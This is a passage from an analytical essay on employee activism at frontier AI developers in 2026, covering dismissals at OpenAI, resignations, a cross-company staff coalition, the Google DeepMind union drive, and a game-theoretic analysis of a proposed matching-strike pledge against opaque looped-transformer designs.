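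Greenblatt's standing with OpenAI changed just as fast. In 2025 he and Pachocki were co-authors. In the summer of 2026 he was reviewing OpenAI's logs for METR, and by September OpenAI's investigators suspected him of leaking its secrets. An employee who messaged him in August could reasonably have believed the company approved of the contact, and couldn't have known how it would look a month later.

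Executives face less of this risk. In early September Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Balesni was doing something similar, but Pachocki, as chief scientist, had far more say over what his company could disclose. That month OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the agreement would specify each company's access and bar both from keeping the other's data. Staff who ran the tests could cite the agreement if their managers later objected.

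OpenAI needs some discretion. It can't list every harmful message in advance, and permission to discuss a proposal doesn't cover handing over a secret design. But it could write down which channels staff may use, who has to clear a document, and what happens after an honest mistake. Such rules would slow staff down, which matters when they are investigating an urgent incident, but most would probably still prefer them to learning the limits only when they are dismissed.

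A coalition working on a shared standard has this problem constantly, because the work is largely talking to rivals' staff and to outsiders like Greenblatt. Whistleblower law gives the coalition's members little protection, since it mainly covers reports to officials. They depend on their employers' continuing consent, and even an employer that agrees with their aim can withdraw that consent.

### Whether the dismissals silenced others

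Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues "are afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees won't tell auditors what is going on. Mowshowitz noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly on the dismissals. This is only indirect evidence that staff are afraid. Korbak and Wang are parties to the dispute, and employees may have kept quiet out of fear, because they didn't know the facts, or because they believed the company. But frightened people are unlikely to identify themselves, so the lack of named witnesses is weak evidence that staff aren't afraid.

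OpenAI replies that its staff argue about safety every day and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. Some evidence supports this. In October it disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers had assessed its safety systems from inside the company, and in November it named METR as one of its four assessors. Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR has therefore not come true, at least not completely. METR says OpenAI redacted some of the pilot findings that METR could share.

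These agreements show that OpenAI still gives outside assessors access, but not whether its employees speak to them freely. METR and the other assessors could find out by asking staff in confidence whether they have withheld concerns since October, and by comparing how often employees approached them before and after the dismissals. Comparing the answers with those from staff at Anthropic, where METR also works, would help separate the effect of the dismissals from a general increase in caution about leaks.

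## Resignations, a standing coalition and a union drive

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, three weeks before OpenAI dismissed its three researchers, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Queally (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*, summarises his complaint as being that the major AI companies care too much about winning the race and too little about keeping control of "superhuman systems". Coxon told the New York Times that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had added to a worry that grew gradually until "it kind of snapped".

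### The colleagues who stayed

After Coxon's announcement, one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* (Isaac and Conger) reports that The New York Times saw the chat, so the quote doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The message can't establish what everyone at Anthropic had been saying, since people who disagreed with Coxon had little reason to post there.

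Other researchers spoke publicly and kept their jobs. On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that the companies needed to slow down. That Friday, Andreas Kirsch, then still at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared the next day, so neither Hubinger nor Kirsch was following its lead.

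Nine people told the New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met before Coxon resigned, after the July break-in, to discuss what to do. His resignation seems to have made it easier for them to say in public what they were already saying to each other. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Leahy has an interest in the story, but his explanation fits the timing.

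Staff also asked for more than they had in July. The petition had asked only for the means to slow down, but some staff were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to six people in The Irish Times version of the report. Two people said workers joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private chats they belonged to. Group chats can produce letters quickly, but nobody in them is responsible for deciding what to do if a company ignores one.

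### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, supplied the usual terms for the choice these employees faced. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and press it to change, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes managers listen, so exit can strengthen voice. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most, and who would have complained, may go first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway. Its most dissatisfied customers moved their goods to lorries, and the railway carried on as badly as before because it could rely on public money.

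AI developers may have the same problem. Suppose eight of the forty people training a company's next model think the company is moving too fast. If they resign one at a time over a year, the company can replace each of them, probably with someone less worried. If all eight say they will leave unless the company delays the next training run, it risks losing a fifth of the team at once. The eight may never have to leave, but each must be willing to, and must trust the other seven to follow through.

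Resignations can also intensify the race between AI developers. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI, partly over safety, and it became one of OpenAI's closest competitors. A worried researcher who moves between the two today weakens one and strengthens the other.

Staying has drawbacks that are easier to overlook. The employee keeps contributing to the work she objects to, and her objections can become routine. Hirschman noted that some American officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in government as tolerated critics, and their colleagues learned to discount their objections in advance. OpenAI says its staff argue about safety every day. Those arguments may be healthy, but a company can also get used to arguments that never change its decisions.

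Sofia Liguori, the Google DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, first spent a long time trying to change the company from inside. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (2026) describes how she considered not returning from maternity leave, but stayed another year after a departing colleague put her in touch with people organising a union. In February 2026 she helped to run a demonstration outside the London office. In April, the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She eventually decided that petitions weren't enough and said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

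Her departure brought some change on free speech. Within weeks Google dropped its lifetime ban on criticism for new hires, and by 1 December it was considering changing existing contracts too, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Google hasn't changed its position on military work, which was the reason she left.

The effect of both resignations depended on people who stayed. Liguori's colleagues checked their own contracts and demanded changes, and Coxon's colleagues confirmed that his fears were common inside Anthropic. A public resignation therefore seems to work best while many sympathetic employees remain. Later resignations will probably also have less effect, since newspapers are unlikely to give them as much attention as they gave Coxon's.

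### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. She acknowledged that AI staff might be wondering whether to leave as well, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition aimed to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

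Enforcing commitments suits a coalition across companies quite well. Developers publish their safety commitments, so employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can discuss them without revealing secrets. A company that has made a commitment has also already accepted the principle, which makes it awkward for executives to call the demand unreasonable. For example, Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but two months later OpenAI announced a much narrower programme. A standing group could have compared the two and asked its members at OpenAI to press for what was missing.

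Many broken promises would be harder to detect. A company that skips a promised test doesn't usually announce it, and an employee who knows can't safely show her evidence to coalition members at rival companies. The coalition could ask outside evaluators to check whether the test was run, or help her make a protected report to a regulator.

A standing coalition's main advantage over a petition is that it can last. The organisers of the February letter on military use had to find signatories and verify their jobs within days, as the Pentagon's deadline approached. A standing coalition could do this in advance, keep a record of what companies had promised, and stay in touch with members who changed employer.

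Mishkin no longer works for a developer, so the coalition's leverage would have to come from members who do. Twenty members who train models at each of three companies would give it considerable power, more than several hundred former employees, who would bring mainly publicity. The New York Times report names no other members and does not cover how many there are, who funds the coalition or how it makes decisions. Someone deciding whether to join would want to know all of this, and also who holds the list of names, particularly after OpenAI asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones.

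The Tech Workers Coalition, a broader organisation, already links staff across technology companies in the United States. It teaches workers how to organise, and one of its core organisers, Joshua Carroll, is a product manager at Google, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). Carroll became involved over Google's work for Israel. The group deals with working conditions and the social effects of technology generally, so it doesn't replace a coalition focused on frontier models.

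### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's London staff have gone further towards organising formally than employees at any other frontier developer. Their union drive includes only Google employees, but its organisers hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED.

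The union drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. Many employees had joined the company believing the pledge would hold. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a software developer said that hundreds of people had signed each of two petitions and that management had ignored both. The developer also said that staff at company meetings got answers written by the communications department.

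Two established unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, wrote to Google in early May 2026 to ask for recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with them. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists what the workers wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the United States military;
- the return of the pledge not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools;
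- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each employee to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds.

Only CWU members at Google DeepMind took part in the vote, in which 98% were in favour. News reports said more broadly that staff had "voted to unionise". Google DeepMind correctly told Fortune (2026) that at this stage "there has been no vote to unionize". If, for example, 300 of 1,200 employees had joined the CWU and all of them voted, a 98% majority would be 294 people, or about a quarter of the workforce. Employees who join a union are also much more likely than their colleagues to want it recognised.

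Later that month, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had handed them to its human resources staff as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith from the start and has listened to staff who oppose a union as well as those who want one.

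On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. WIRED reported that the union would represent roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, and neither account gives a date for it.

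The unions can prove their support without revealing to Google who signed. In Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, the unions promise to share signatories' details only with the Central Arbitration Committee or Acas, which will check them confidentially. Google will have to take a count by the committee seriously without seeing the names, whereas executives could learn little from the anonymous signatures on the February letter.

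A union drive can still fail at the ballot. Staff at the British offices of Rockstar Games, the developer of Grand Theft Auto, voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union in a ballot that closed on 26 November, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Turnout was 93.2%, so apathy doesn't explain the result. Rockstar had dismissed 31 union members a year earlier, and a tribunal has yet to decide whether the dismissals were unlawful. Fear may have influenced some votes, although Rockstar attributes the result to good relations with its staff. Google DeepMind's employees have different grievances and may vote differently, but the unions' campaign so far provides little evidence about the views of the hundreds of people who have neither joined nor spoken.

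### What recognition would cover

The unions have formally requested much less than the workers demand. In its petition, Unite asks for collective bargaining over "pay, hours & holidays", the subjects that compulsory recognition normally covers in Britain. Google DeepMind described the request the same way when it rejected it in May, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Employees told Steinhorn that the company now argues they could negotiate only on such matters, not on which contracts or technologies they work on.

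If Google is right about this, a union could win the ballot and still have no right to bargain over military contracts. It would, however, have elected representatives who could raise the subject in regular meetings with management. The developer who spoke to The National expected to do that, and said that if management ignored the union, staff would discuss a "research strike". Those taking part would stop work that was likely to improve Google's main AI products, such as Gemini, while the existing versions kept running. The strike would do Google little harm until a rival released a better model and Google had nothing ready to compete with it.

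The individual right of refusal is probably the easiest of the workers' four demands for Google to grant. A manager could reassign an objector and give the project to a colleague, so the right would stop a project only if most of the people with the necessary skills used it. Ending existing contracts would cost the company far more. Google says it is proud to support national security alongside other AI developers, and that it remains committed to appropriate human oversight of autonomous weapons.

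Staff also disagree among themselves. Liguori sees broad agreement at Google DeepMind on the two limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, but says military work in general is "a much more debated topic". Many of her colleagues think Western countries need AI to defend themselves against Russia and China. A union must represent those people too, so it may be able to unite its members behind a ban on fully autonomous weapons but not behind withdrawal from every military contract.

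This also affects whether the drive could spread. One Google DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI wiping out humanity than about contracts with war departments. Liguori thinks attention to "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for what they are choosing to do now. An Anthropic researcher who shares Coxon's fears might disagree with Liguori about which danger is more urgent but still want the same right to refuse work. Demands for staff rights may therefore spread between companies more easily than demands about any particular danger.

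A third union, Prospect, can already recruit in the British offices of Meta, which has about 5,000 staff there, and Google, which has more than 7,000. It signed an agreement with Meta in September and one with Google on 2 November. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, notes that a new law had just given unions a right of access to workplaces. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI, but not over how fast to train new models. Still, if it recruited researchers at both companies, they would have what a group chat lacks, a shared organisation with its own officials and lawyers.

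### The 2023 letter at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees forced the company to reverse a major decision once, in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday. By the following week, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and the signatories wrote that it had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to remove Altman, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

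The letter is a clear case of exit strengthening voice. The board could have found a new chief executive but could not have run the company without staff. The employees were not the only reason Altman returned, since investors and Microsoft were also pressing for it. Still, it is hard to see how the directors could have held out against nine-tenths of the workforce.

Few of the conditions that made the threat so strong would apply to a demand for a slowdown. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, whereas about 3% had signed the pacing petition on its first evening, by Andrew Trask's count. Employees in 2023 also had a financial reason to sign, because investors were preparing to buy shares from them at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Employees who demanded a delay to the next model would be risking some of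 the value of their shares.

Moving to Microsoft, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do, would also have given them what they wanted, which was to continue the same work under the same leader. Staff who want AI development to slow down can't get that by moving to another frontier developer. They would have to stop doing the work altogether or, as a proposal for matching strikes suggests, persuade the rival's staff to stop too.

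### The power of scarce researchers

A small number of researchers may be able to influence their employers without a letter signed by 700 people. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, competition for top researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. She suggests that any deal the companies make with the government or each other will also have to satisfy their top scientists.

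Her best example is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California.

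An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, that the company's policy positions ultimately depend on how quickly its own technology is advancing. People close to the companies also said executives had adapted to a political backlash against AI and now wanted to shape rules they expected to come anyway. Both influences would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction as its staff did, so the change in policy can't show how much the staff contributed. The donation is somewhat better evidence of the staff's influence, because researchers had objected to that particular group and Brockman then withheld the money.

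One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. This suggests that the researchers' influence was visible outside the company, although the source may have wanted a company that was easier to deal with. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

The companies gave up fairly little in making these concessions. OpenAI can support an audit bill without falling behind Anthropic, especially if the bill applies to both. Curi doesn't report a case in which researchers stopped a training run or made a company give up a profitable product. OpenAI also dismissed the three safety researchers the day before her article appeared, although such researchers were presumably still scarce. Scarcity gives a company a reason to keep a researcher, but it may still dismiss him if it thinks it can no longer trust him.

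The people with the most bargaining power need a coalition least. A researcher whom three companies are trying to hire can get a meeting with her chief executive, while an ordinary engineer can't and so gains much more from acting with others. A coalition therefore has to attract some people who could do well enough without it. Appeals to their self-interest are unlikely to work, so it would have to persuade them that their private access isn't achieving enough.

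Google DeepMind's organisers think the whole London office has some of this power. They told Steinhorn that the company worries about losing researchers, that it has made no layoffs in years, and that new recruits would struggle to catch up because the technology changes so fast. The organisers have an interest in believing this, but Google's behaviour is consistent with it. Employees describe management as "timid" towards the union. In 2024, by contrast, Google dismissed at least 28 people in the United States over sit-ins against its Israeli cloud contract. It said they had physically disrupted its offices, which the union campaign in London hasn't done.

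### Shares and automation

Technology workers have rarely formed unions, partly because their employers pay them in shares. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs in the United States belong to a union. Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, adds that many see themselves as professionals on the same side as management. But she thinks their idealism can also bring them together, because people who chose the job believing technology would help society may feel betrayed when it doesn't.

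In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to list their shares within a year. These plans give staff more power, because a company about to sell shares to the public badly wants to avoid a strike or a run of resignations, which would lead investors to ask what the staff knew. But they also discourage staff from using that power, because an employee who has waited years to sell her shares could lose a fortune if the listing failed. Once she can sell after a listing, she can afford to resign, and the employees most able to take the risk of organising may leave instead.

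Automation is the more serious threat to staff power, which depends on researchers being hard to replace. If AI systems can do most of a researcher's work, her departure won't delay the company much. During a strike, its models could keep running experiments under the supervision of a few loyal managers. Google DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that this was a reason to unionise now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too. Staff elsewhere in the industry have similar fears, and more than half a dozen technology workers told Tech Policy Press that they were organising to regain a voice they used to have at work.

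The decline may not be steady. While AI systems still need people to choose their problems and check their results, each of those people directs more work than before, so a refusal by a small team could delay a great deal of research. For a time, a few researchers might have more power than hundreds do now. But the company would know this and could choose the team's members for their loyalty.

Liguori believes that developers "cannot afford strikes" because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all need constant maintenance by people. That was probably true in December 2026, but developers are trying to automate maintenance as well as research. A union agreement or coalition could outlast the shortage of workers that made it possible, but it would be much weaker if the company no longer needed its members' work. Employees who want a binding limit on their company's research therefore have a reason to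 ask for it while a refusal to work would still delay the next model.

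## A proposal for matching strikes at rival developers

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, proposed a way for researchers to use their bargaining power before automation removes it. Under a matching strike pledge, staff at one developer would promise to stop work if their employer took a particular step, in return for the same promise from a rival's staff.

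In his example, OpenAI's researchers refuse an order to build a looped transformer, and Sam Altman tells them that Anthropic will build one first if they don't. The researchers then contact an organised group at Anthropic, whose members promise to strike if Anthropic builds one. Altman's argument fails because neither company can switch to the design without losing the people it needs to build it.

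Alexander doesn't think these groups need official recognition as unions. Two employees acting together would be enough to start one, and they could call it a "research council" if "union" sounded too hostile. He says the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting employees who were interested. He relies more on the scarcity of top researchers than on legal rights, and expects a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to leave.

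He suggests several other uses for such groups:

- making it harder for a company to dismiss people on false grounds;
- setting a date by which companies must give independent evaluators the access they promised in September;
- demanding figures on how a company divides its computing power, and on how quickly AI is taking over its research;
- making executives' promises more believable, because staff would object publicly if the company broke them.

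He thinks recursive self-improvement would be a good first issue because it threatens researchers' own jobs and so might attract colleagues who don't worry about an AI catastrophe. In his most ambitious scenario, two groups negotiate the beginnings of a pause and force their employers to accept it. A government could then build it into an international agreement.

He concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design, that a company could replace the strikers, and that his example may be on the edge of what the law allows. He also thinks AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027.

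### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep readable designs or switch to the looped one. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each company, with OpenAI's number first.

| | Anthropic holds | Anthropic switches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| OpenAI switches | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

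If Anthropic holds, OpenAI gets 3 by holding and 4 by switching. If Anthropic switches, OpenAI gets 0 by holding and 1 by switching. OpenAI does better by switching in either case, and so does Anthropic. So both switch and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held.

Now suppose that staff at both companies have made the pledge. If a company switches, its staff strike with probability *p*, and a strike reduces the company's payoff by *s*. If its rival holds, a company gets 3 by holding and an average of 4 − *ps* by switching. If its rival switches, it gets 0 by holding and an average of 1 − *ps* by switching. Holding is better in both cases if *ps* is greater than 1.

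If a strike would lower a company's payoff by 2, the threat deters executives from switching only if they think a strike is more likely than not. If they put the probability at three-quarters, for example, a company that switched alone would get 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it gets by holding. Both companies then hold, and nobody has to strike. Each company gets 3 instead of 1, so the staff's threat makes their own company better off.

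A pledge at only one company would do harm. If OpenAI's staff made it alone, Anthropic would still switch to the opaque design. OpenAI would then hold to avoid the strike and get 0, less than the 1 it would have had without any pledge, while Anthropic would get 4. The pledge would fail to prevent the opaque design and would give Anthropic the lead. OpenAI's staff would therefore be wise to make their pledge conditional on one from Anthropic's staff.

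Some research on AI races supports promises backed by penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. Developers in the model could promise to work safely and accept a penalty if they broke their word. These promises led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario in the model, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalty. Punishing all risk-takers, including those who had promised nothing, could make things worse.

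However, those developers chose to accept the penalty, whereas OpenAI's executives wouldn't have agreed to a strike. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises this research, the work treated development as either safe or unsafe and left conditional strategies for later study. A matching pledge is a conditional strategy, so the results are encouraging but not a direct test.

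### When companies can restrain each other

In the worked example, each company decides only once. In practice, a company that holds back this month can start racing next month if it sees its rival racing, and fear of that response may restrain both. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two companies can change their speed at any time.

Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if either company gets ahead of it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The outcome depends largely on the size of that risk:

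- If the risk is low, lasting restraint fails, because either company gains by racing.
- If the risk is high, the companies can restrain each other, and a race at full speed by both is no longer stable.
- In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.

In one illustration of the middle case, the leading company faces a rival that never slows down. The leader gets 0.3448 times its initial profit if it races too. If it lets the rival catch up before it resumes racing, it gets 0.3396 times its initial profit, about 1.5% less. The leader would prefer to slow down if it expected the rival to slow down too after catching up.

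A matching pledge could provide some of that confidence, even if executives weren't sure that staff would go through with a strike. In the low-risk case, the pledge would have to do much more, since the companies have no reason of their own to hold back. In the high-risk case, they might hold back without it. Nobody has measured the risk that OpenAI and Anthropic face in these terms. Their behaviour depends on how large their executives believe the risk is. It also depends on how much the executives care about losses beyond their own profits, which the model leaves out.

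### A third developer

Suppose Meta has no organised staff and builds the looped transformer whatever the other two do. OpenAI and Anthropic now gain less by holding back together, because customers can get the new design from Meta. Say the value of both holding falls from 3 to 1 for each, and nothing else changes. If its rival holds, a company now gets 1 by holding and 4 − *ps* by building, so it will hold only if *ps* is greater than 3. If a strike reduces a company's gain by 2, even a certain strike won't make it hold.

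The two companies wouldn't necessarily both switch, however. With a three-quarters chance of a strike that lowers its payoff by 2, a company that switches alone gets 2.5, which it prefers to the 1 it gets if both hold. If its rival has already switched, it gets 0 by holding and −0.5 by switching, so it holds. One company would therefore switch while the other held. Each would want to be the one that switched, so the pledges might encourage a rush to move first.

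This result assumes that nothing else changes. A company that switched alone would have to compete with Meta's version, so 4 is probably too high. If that number fell to 2, switching alone would again be worth only 1 more than holding, and *ps* would only have to exceed 1. A third developer therefore damages the pledges most when a company can still gain a lot by joining it.

*Obsolete* lists seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, that agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI or services in classified work for "any lawful use". If staff at Google and OpenAI had stopped the work, the Pentagon would still have had five other suppliers, although not all of them train the most capable models. Far fewer companies could build a competitive looped transformer, so a strike over design would leave fewer companies able to do the work than a strike over military sales.

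Meta's staff may yet organise. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, reports that more than 1,600 of them signed a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI models. An employee in London began a union drive, believed that 500 members would be enough for recognition, and described the early sign-ups as good. These employees were angry about layoffs and workplace monitoring, and signing a pledge on model design would mean risking their jobs over a different issue. Alexander's idea of starting with automation looks more promising at Meta, since many of the staff already suspect that they are training their replacements, but it offers no comparable way to reach DeepSeek's staff in China.

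### Whether staff would strike

It is easy to promise to strike while a strike seems unlikely. By the time staff have to keep the promise, the company has already done what the promise was meant to prevent. The strikers would lose pay, and perhaps their jobs, to delay a project that their colleagues had begun. Executives know this and may take the promise less seriously.

Employees' shares add to the cost of striking. A contributor to *What if AI safety employees unionised* struggles to imagine a large fraction of staff giving up unvested stock options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted that Anthropic was due to list its shares on 19 November, which would let its employees see each day how much they would be risking. Another contributor to the discussion points out that people who resign lose all their bargaining power with the company. Strikers keep theirs while they remain employees,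 so a strike is easier to repeat or settle.

The effect of a pledge also depends on how many people keep it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten engineers run a company's large training runs and that a strike stops the work only if at least eight of them join. If each engineer independently has an 80% chance of keeping the promise, the chance of an effective strike is about 68%. If each has a 70% chance, it falls to about 38%. With a strike cost of 2, the first group would deter the company in the two-firm example and the second wouldn't, even though their members' chances of keeping the promise differ by only 10 percentage points.

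Real engineers would watch each other, so a strike would probably attract either nearly all of them or very few. An organiser could use this by making the promise binding only once eight people had signed. Nobody would then risk striking with two colleagues while the other seven kept working. The organiser would also need to confirm on the day that the eight were still willing, since an early defection could discourage the rest.

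Some employees would disagree with the cause. A reply in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* says it isn't obvious that workers care as much about safety as management does. The pacing petition is weak evidence that employees would strike, since most employees of the companies didn't sign it and signing didn't commit anyone to stop work. Alexander's plan can succeed with a minority, but only if that minority includes people whose absence would stop the training run.

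A strike that failed to stop the run might still help. In an older forum discussion, *stop pushing the bus*, one participant favours a strike by every AI researcher because it would cause real delay, but thinks it unrealistic. A smaller strike might attract attention, and people arguing for new rules could then point to researchers who had done more than express concern. This claim is weaker than Alexander's, because a strike for publicity can influence a legislature over several months, whereas in his example executives must expect so much disruption that they never build the model.

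### Whether the company could manage without them

Even if every signatory kept the pledge, it would fail in the two-firm example unless a strike cost the company more than 1. That cost depends on how many other people can do the strikers' work and how long it takes to train replacements.

Refusals by individuals would probably do the company little harm. A contributor to *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* guesses that someone who declined to make models more capable would usually keep the job but lose influence, because the company would rather have a less useful employee than a martyr for safety. That arrangement suits the company unless the manager has nobody else to do the work.

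Technology companies have also become more willing to confront their staff. In Smith's *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, the organiser JS Tan says that employers at first gave way to protests, but later retaliated against people who wrote open letters, walked out or tried to unionise. He cites Elon Musk's dismissal of 80% of Twitter's staff as a leading example of how far employers would go. Twitter stayed online, which might encourage an executive facing a strike. But a company needs more people to design and train a new model than to keep an existing service running, and a strike over a looped transformer would target the new model.

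Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that technology workers in general have recently lost much of their power, especially because of AI. Frontier researchers are still an exception, as their pay shows, but people disagree widely about how long this will last. *AI #194*, another issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo made an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 his baseline scenario after METR published a report on how fast AI research was accelerating. Mowshowitz saw a real chance of large disruption in 2027 but thought many people had changed their forecasts too much.

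Even partial automation would help a company wait out a short strike, and strikers could not expect its models to stop work in sympathy. *Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* (2026) argues that it would be harder for AI systems than for human workers to gain leverage over a company, even once they are as important to it. A pledge made in 2026 might therefore need regular review, even if everyone who signed it stayed willing to strike.

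### How each side would know

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have duties of secrecy, so neither group can tell the other what its company is building. The pledge partly avoids this problem, because each group has to watch only its own employer. Anthropic's staff don't need to see OpenAI's design as long as they trust OpenAI's staff to recognise a looped transformer and strike. A strike is also hard to hide, so Anthropic's staff would learn that OpenAI had crossed the agreed line without learning how the model worked.

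The absence of a strike at OpenAI is harder to interpret. The company may have kept to readable designs, or it may have given the project to a small team that never signed. The signatories may also know about the model but have become too afraid to strike. In that case, Anthropic's staff could end up protecting OpenAI's lead by keeping a promise that OpenAI's staff had already abandoned.

Fudenberg and Koh show why restraint is harder when companies are slow to learn what their rivals have built. In one version of their model, each company can see only what its rival has deployed, which lags behind what the rival has built internally. A company that breaks the arrangement can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. If the risk is low enough, restraint fails however short the lag is. At intermediate risk, restraint survives only if the lag is shorter than a certain limit, and if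 the risk is high enough, restraint is possible at any lag.

Staff could shorten this lag because they often know about a model months before its release. They would have to act before the model was finished, though, because a strike that began on launch day would give the rival no earlier warning than the launch itself.

Outside checks might help people trust the silence. But the METR employees inside Anthropic can't see model architecture, so they couldn't confirm that a design was readable. According to *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time and asked other developers to do the same as a way of pacing progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Such figures could help staff enforce a limit on capabilities, but they wouldn't show whether a model wrote its reasoning down. Redwood Research's proposed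 reports on opaque serial depth would be closer to what a pledge on looped transformers needs.

### Who decides that a company has broken the line

Alexander doesn't say who would make this decision, and he uses a design with a clear name as his example, which makes the decision look somewhat easier than it is. In *The Specter Of Neuralese*, he explains that a modern transformer already passes its intermediate results through roughly 100 layers, as numbers that people can't yet read, before it produces a word. A looped design extends this unreadable stretch. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much more of it would justify a strike.

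An executive could also describe the model as a small experiment, or say that better monitoring tools had made the loop harmless. Some of the staff might agree. If each group judged its own employer, its members would have a strong reason to accept these explanations, because rejecting them would mean going on strike. If each group judged the other's employer, it would lack the evidence and might suspect the worst. A panel of outside experts acceptable to both groups would be more credible if the companies let it see enough evidence. The groups would also have to agree on the panel and the limit before either company wanted to exceed that limit.

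The proposal depends as much on staff judging breaches accurately as on their willingness to strike. Suppose staff sometimes strike by mistake at a company that has held, with probability *q*. Holding then costs the company *qs* on average, and the condition in the two-firm example becomes (*p* − *q*) × *s* greater than 1. With a strike cost of 2, a 70% chance of a strike after a breach is enough if staff never make mistakes. It isn't enough if they also strike 30% of the time when the company has held, because the company then gains too little by holding. A pledge with a vague limit could therefore lead to too many mistaken strikes and fail, even if staff were very willing to strike.

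### Whether executives might want the threat

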